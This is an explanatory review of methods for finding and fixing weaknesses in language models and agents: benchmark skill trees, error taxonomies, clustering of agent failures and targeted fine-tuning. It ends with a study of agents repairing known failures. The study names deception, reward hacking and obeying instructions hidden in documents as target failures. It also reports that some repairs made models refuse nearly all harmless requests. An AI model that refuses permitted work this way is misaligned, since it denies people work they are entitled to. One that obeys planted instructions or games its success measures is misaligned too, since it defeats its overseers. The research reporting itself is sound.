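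EvalTree counts a branch as weak if a binomial test shows that its accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 60%, a branch with 8 right answers out of 20 has a p-value of 0.057, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. A branch with 16 out of 40 has the same accuracy but a p-value of 0.008, so it counts as weak. EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree searches further down and may report only abstract algebra.

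The tests don't correct for the number of branches, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. That is a crude substitute for a proper correction, but they also checked the results on held-out questions. A language model picked out the test questions that required each reported skill, and the tested models did worse on these than on questions matching the weaknesses reported by two rival methods. Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, and EvalTree generally recovered them best. It cost about a twentieth as much to run as one rival and about an eighth as much as the other.

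A model can score poorly on a branch because of a fault in the scoring. On one branch of Chatbot Arena about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them. Fine-tuning GPT-4 to rank higher there would have made it worse by training it to comply with toxic requests.

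Sorting by skill also misses weaknesses that cut across skills. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them, and some of its 25 clusters combine general-knowledge questions with programming tasks. The clusters overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.119 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although a permutation test suggests that the pattern isn't due to chance. Even if a mixed cluster has a common cause, someone still has to find a description that covers both kinds of task.

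### ErrorMap: sorting by kind of mistake

ErrorMap categorizes a model's errors by analyzing its wrong answers. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and, if available, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting evidence, and gives the first major error a short title. Further model calls merge the titles into at most 25 categories, revise the categories as more titles come in, and then assign every error to one. The process can repeat within each category.

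Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 failures from 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The most common is faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out a required element, which they say has received little research attention. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning or knowledge questions, about 44% of errors were mistakes such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving something out, which had little to do with reasoning. A low score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't establish that a model needs more training in reasoning.

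The categories covered 95.2% of the errors. As a test of the assignments, a second model chose between each sampled error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is lenient because guessing would score 50% and most random alternatives are obviously wrong. The titles are less stable. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of titles by hand, the two titles in 25 pairs referred to different errors. Choosing the first major error is meant to limit this variation, but an analyst still has to decide which errors are major.

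A deeper problem with treating these categories as bugs is that they describe the model's answers, not its inputs. "Left something out", for example, contains only errors, so its error rate is always 100%. To get an informative rate, someone has to translate the mistake into a type of input, such as "questions that ask for a complete list", and count how often the model fails on it. A method like JANUS can also test this kind of property against decoys. ErrorAtlas shows which mistakes are common, but it leaves the user to identify the inputs and measure the failure rate.

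### Clustering what agents do

A transcript of an agent's work can contain hundreds of steps, so the 2026 tools differ mainly in what they compare. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds every step, clusters the steps with k-means and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. This is practical for millions of steps because no language model has to read them all. But the clusters describe actions, many of which may be harmless. Dar also notes that long blocks of code in a step can distort the clusters.

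*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) compares the structure of whole runs. It divided 1,666 failed runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent, into two clusters. In one, the runs averaged 99 steps and the agent was stuck in a loop of edits. In the other, they averaged 29 steps, and the agent gave up early and nearly always submitted something that failed. The patterns are recognisable, but the number of clusters was fixed at two. On another dataset, the same procedure put 122 of 123 failed runs in one cluster.

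The most thorough of these tools, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026), tries to group failures by cause. It adapts benchmark tasks into new ones, runs an agent on them and has a language model explain each failure. The explanation covers what the agent did wrong, when it happened, which feature of the task triggered it and what would have corrected it. A report file may be missing because the agent stopped before saving it or because its attempt to save it failed, and these failures need different repairs.

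ProbeAgent embeds the explanations and links the most similar pairs, with a language model deciding many of the borderline ones. Links alone aren't enough, because a chain of them can join failures that have little in common. Each group $K$ with more than one member must therefore also satisfy

$$d_{\text{in}}(K) - d_{\text{out}}(K) \ge \mu$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the average similarity between members, $d_{\text{out}}$ is the highest similarity between a member and any outsider, and $\mu$ is 0.02 in the main analysis. In a test on 961 failures with a stricter margin, removing this condition put 650 of them into one group. A language model then writes a description, which has to fit every member and none of the 15 most similar outsiders.

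Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and supporting software and produced 536 descriptions. One describes agents that plan a necessary action but never carry it out. Two annotators judged 30 failures, each paired with its own description and a similar one from another group. They accepted the right description 90.0% of the time and rejected the wrong one 83.3%. This test is harder than ErrorMap's, but 30 failures is a small sample.

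The 565 groups averaged about two failures each, and only 27 contained failures from more than one combination. The 264 failures labelled "incomplete" under a set of fixed categories were spread across 163 groups. Many group descriptions probably fit just one failure, which isn't enough to establish a bug. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) also clustered agents' failures. Most of its clusters contained one to three items, and the results depended on the choice of embedding and threshold.

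### Testing whether an agent's error recurs

ProbeAgent's best feature is testing explanations on new tasks. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the result, ProbeAgent might build a database task that also requires a saved file. It classes an error as a recurring behaviour if the error appears in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations, of which 25 had fewer than three new tasks, too few for a full test. Among the other 94, the agent's error never recurred for 48, recurred occasionally for 26, and recurred reliably enough to meet the standard for 20, or about a fifth. Fine-tuning on all of the explanations would therefore mean training largely on one-off mistakes.

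The test seems sensitive enough to take the 48 seriously. With three attempts at each of three new tasks, an error that occurs independently in 30% of attempts would appear at least once 96% of the time. But the test includes no comparison tasks without the supposed trigger, so if an agent often forgets to save files, an explanation of that error would pass whatever trigger it named. *TRUE* (2026) comes closer to testing causes in reasoning problems by adding a suspected source of difficulty to questions the model gets right and removing it from questions it gets wrong.

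Building valid tasks is difficult too. Over 1,451 rounds, automatic checks rejected 349 of ProbeAgent's proposed tasks, and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that would have let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Even when tasks are valid, some clusters don't describe agents' errors, and *OmicsBench* set aside three of its clusters for this reason.

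### Training on the weaknesses found

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the failures AutoDetect finds make useful training data. They fine-tuned models on about 1,000 of its questions with GPT-4's reference answers, and compared them with models fine-tuned on questions from three other methods. Self-Instruct generates varied questions without looking for failures, while OPRO and PAIR search for failures without AutoDetect's list of topics. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on tests of following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

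| Test | Before | Self-Instruct | OPRO | PAIR | AutoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 32.3% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 37.2% | 42.5% |
| GSM8K | 18.9% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| MATH | 2.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| HumanEval | 13.4% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

AutoDetect's data gave the best results on every test. Self-Instruct's untargeted data produced about a quarter to two thirds of that gain, much like the generic photographs in the AdaVision experiment. Some of the leads were small. On HumanEval, AutoDetect was ahead of Self-Instruct by about seven of the 164 problems.

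A high failure rate doesn't guarantee good training data. On instruction-following, 72.9% of OPRO's questions exposed a failure, compared with 56.8% of AutoDetect's, but training on OPRO's questions improved the model much less. Cheng and colleagues found that the questions from OPRO and PAIR kept exposing the same few weaknesses. They also trained Llama 2 7B on failures found in GPT-3.5, which helped less than training it on its own failures. This suggests that the best data depend on the model, although GPT-3.5's failures may have been too hard for a weaker model to learn from.

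Stronger models gained less. Llama 3 70B improved from 42.3% to 46.9% on MATH but only from 92.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. A system that relies on GPT-4's answers can also do little to improve a model that is already as good as GPT-4.

EvalTree's experiment better isolates the effect of topic choice. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new training questions, guided either by a weakness that EvalTree had found or by a general description of what the benchmark tests. Both sets were the same size, and the same model wrote their answers. On MATH, training Llama 3.1 8B on the targeted questions improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the general ones, averaged over five runs. Targeted questions also worked best for a programming model on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code. They did slightly better than questions from the benchmark's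 profiling set, which should have had an advantage because they were more like the test questions.

This is good evidence for targeting weaknesses, but part of the benefit may come from listing specific skills. A model asked repeatedly for questions about "mathematical reasoning" may keep writing similar ones, and a list of narrow topics makes them more varied. Specificity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because guidance from two rival methods that also name specific weaknesses worked less well than EvalTree's. A comparison with randomly chosen branches of the tree would show how much it matters to choose the ones where the model is weak.

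A list of known failures can help an agent without any fine-tuning. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a list from an agent's own transcripts and adds it to the agent's instructions. With this list, SWE-agent solved 70% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 68% with an existing hand-written list and 60% when it instead reflected on its own failed attempts. Most of the gain over reflection seems to come from having any list of failures, since tailoring the list to the agent added only two points.

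### Repairing ten known failures

The August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner starts after the stage that these tools automate. The researchers chose in advance ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The study therefore tests whether AI agents can repair known failures and provides no evidence that they can discover unknown ones. The researchers note that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

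The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each proposed repair got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model had written. AutoDetect, by contrast, trained models on GPT-4's answers, so some of its gains may have come from imitating a better model.

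The repairs also reduced nearly all the failures in open-ended conversations, where another model invented new situations to provoke the behaviour. For seven of the failures, the automated agents' best method beat every idea from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

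When the agents worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a related benchmark they hadn't used and worsened the score on another. In a similar test on harmful requests, many of the highest-scoring methods worked by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. These methods failed a separate check for over-refusal, and the most extreme left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests.

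The repairs had mixed effects on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed level or rose for eight of the ten repaired models, and maths scores stayed level or rose for seven. The repair for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lowered the maths score by 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

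None of these drops was large enough on its own to fail the study's check, which rejected a repair only if the repaired model's confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. But if the repairs had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some comparisons share an original model, so they aren't fully independent, but a real loss is still much more likely than chance.

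With 200 prompts, the check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. Catching a 5-point loss by the same rule would take more than 1,000 prompts, and IFEval has only 541. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt, as Harmon and colleagues do, would take fewer prompts.
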